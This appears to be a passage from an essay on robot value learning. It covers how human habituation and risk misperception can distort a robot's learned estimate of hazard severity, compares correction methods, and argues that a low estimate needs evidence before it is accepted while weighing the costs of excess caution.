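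A job title is not enough to show that someone judges risk well. Bontempo, Bottom and Weber (1997), in *Cross-cultural differences in risk perception*, asked students in four places and a group of Taiwanese security analysts to rate how risky various lotteries were. The ratings differed by nationality but not between students and analysts. Lotteries are very different from industrial robots, but the result is a reason to test experts' judgement of risk instead of assuming it is good.

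A designer can check for habituation by comparing current practice with the original safety standard. Suppose the site's first rules required 9.4 levels of care around a colleague, and operators now take 4.4, the drop that made a collision look 32 times less serious. The designer should then ask what changed. If the company has fitted soft padding to the arm, less care may be reasonable. If the only change is two years without an accident, the old standard is probably the better guide. At NASA, this would have meant judging O-ring damage against the original design instead of the previous flights.

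The original standard can also be wrong. The people who wrote it may have feared the new machine, or copied a rule from a more dangerous one. A gap between rules and practice is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure severity. No one seems to have published a test of such checks in a value-learning system.

Habituated operators may no longer consider slowing down. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person considered. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at a goal, and so crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, and it learned badly mistaken values. Similarly, a learner may interpret a fast pass of the arm as a deliberate choice and infer that a collision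 hardly matters.

Freedman and colleagues note that a robot can easily detect one kind of mistake. If a person does something the robot's model treats as impossible, the model must be wrong, and the robot should return to a safe default behaviour. This check won't detect habituation, because the model already includes moving the arm quickly among the operator's options.

The designer could instead draw the operator's attention back to the danger. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that identifies features its first demonstrations left unclear, then asks the person to demonstrate again while paying attention to those features. The learner treats each set of demonstrations as reliable mainly for the features the person was attending to. An operator who has stopped thinking about the colleague could repeat the job with the colleague in mind. But the request might make the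 operator unusually nervous, so the new demonstrations could exaggerate the danger that the first ones understated.

### Treating care as a warning

None of these methods is reliable enough for a designer to accept a very low severity estimate just because people take little care. Care around a hazard suggests that someone thinks it could do harm, but people may take little care because they misjudge the odds, have stopped noticing the hazard, or can't do anything about it. A cautious designer could therefore raise the estimate when people take care, but require accident data, tests or expert assessment before lowering it below a set minimum.

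The one-step model shows why it makes sense to treat high and low estimates differently. Suppose the true loss is 1,000 seconds and one careless pass in ten would hit someone. The table shows the results for robots that know the true odds but have learned different severities. All figures are in seconds per pass.

| Severity the robot has learned | Time spent on care | Average loss from collisions | Total cost |
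|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a thousand times too low) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 125 (eight times too low) | 0.64 | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 (correct) | 0.94 | 0.14 | 1.09 |
| 8,000 (eight times too high) | 1.24 | 0.02 | 1.26 |
| 1,000,000 (a thousand times too high) | 1.94 | Less than 0.01 | 1.94 |

Compared with the correct estimate, a severity estimate eight times too low adds about four times as much loss as one eight times too high. For thousandfold errors, the ratio is more than 100. Even a huge overestimate adds only a second of care to each pass.

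The argument is much weaker when caution has serious drawbacks. If the robot can't slow down and can only avoid harm by refusing the job, an exaggerated severity estimate could make it useless. Excess caution can also expose people to other dangers, as it did for travellers who drove instead of flying after September 11. A rescue robot that moves slowly to avoid bruising people may take too long to get them out of a burning building.

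A designer therefore has to measure the drawbacks of the extra caution, including its effects on other risks. Saunders and colleagues did something similar when they set their Blocker's threshold. They could start with a very low threshold, which made the Blocker stop many harmless actions, and then raise it until the agent could learn the game.

The robot may not always need a single estimate of severity. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about behaviour in new conditions stay valid even when the data fit many different rewards. If every plausible severity leads to the same plan, the robot can carry it out. If a severity of 1,000 favours one route and 8,000 favours another, that is a good time to ask a person or collect more evidence.

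### Which methods address which distortions

Designers who combine these methods have to avoid correcting the same error twice. If workers overrate the odds eightfold, dividing the original estimate of 8,000 by eight gives the right answer, 1,000, whether the eight comes from their stated beliefs or from calibration. Dividing by both gives 125, which is too low by a factor of eight and more dangerous than an estimate that is too high by the same factor.

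The table compares the methods on four common distortions. Many entries are inferences from how a method works, because few researchers have tested these corrections on people's behaviour around real hazards.

| Method | Misjudged probability | Dread | Probability neglect | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for beliefs and divide them out | Corrects it if people act on the odds they state | Leaves it in, but helps to isolate it | Fails when people know the odds and ignore them | Misses changes in feeling |
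| Calibrate on known harms | Corrects errors that are constant across the class | Corrects it for similarly dreaded hazards, but may remove a value | Works only at similar odds | Works only if the known hazards are equally familiar |
| Learn the bias from known rewards | Possible, but simple assumptions did as well in simulations | Possible if the training tasks include it | Possible if the training tasks vary the odds | Possible if the training tasks include it |
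| Model risk attitudes | Needs correct beliefs from elsewhere | Captures some of it | Reduces the error, but misfits people who ignore the odds | Little help |
| Use accident records and judgements of injuries | Avoids it where records are good | Avoids dread of the hazard, but not of the injury | Avoids it if people judge injuries without odds | Avoids it, but may miss rare harms |
| Have people label catastrophes | Depends on the labellers | May copy it | Gives no measure of severity to correct | Helps if the labellers still notice the danger |
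| Choose demonstrators by testing their predictions | Helps with frequent events | Little help | Little help unless the test varies the odds | May help if feedback includes close passes |
| Compare practice with the original standard | Can reveal changes, not long-standing errors | May restore it | Little help | Detects it, but can't prove the standard right |
| Treat care only as a warning | Limits underestimates | Accepts overestimates | Accepts overestimates | Limits underestimates |
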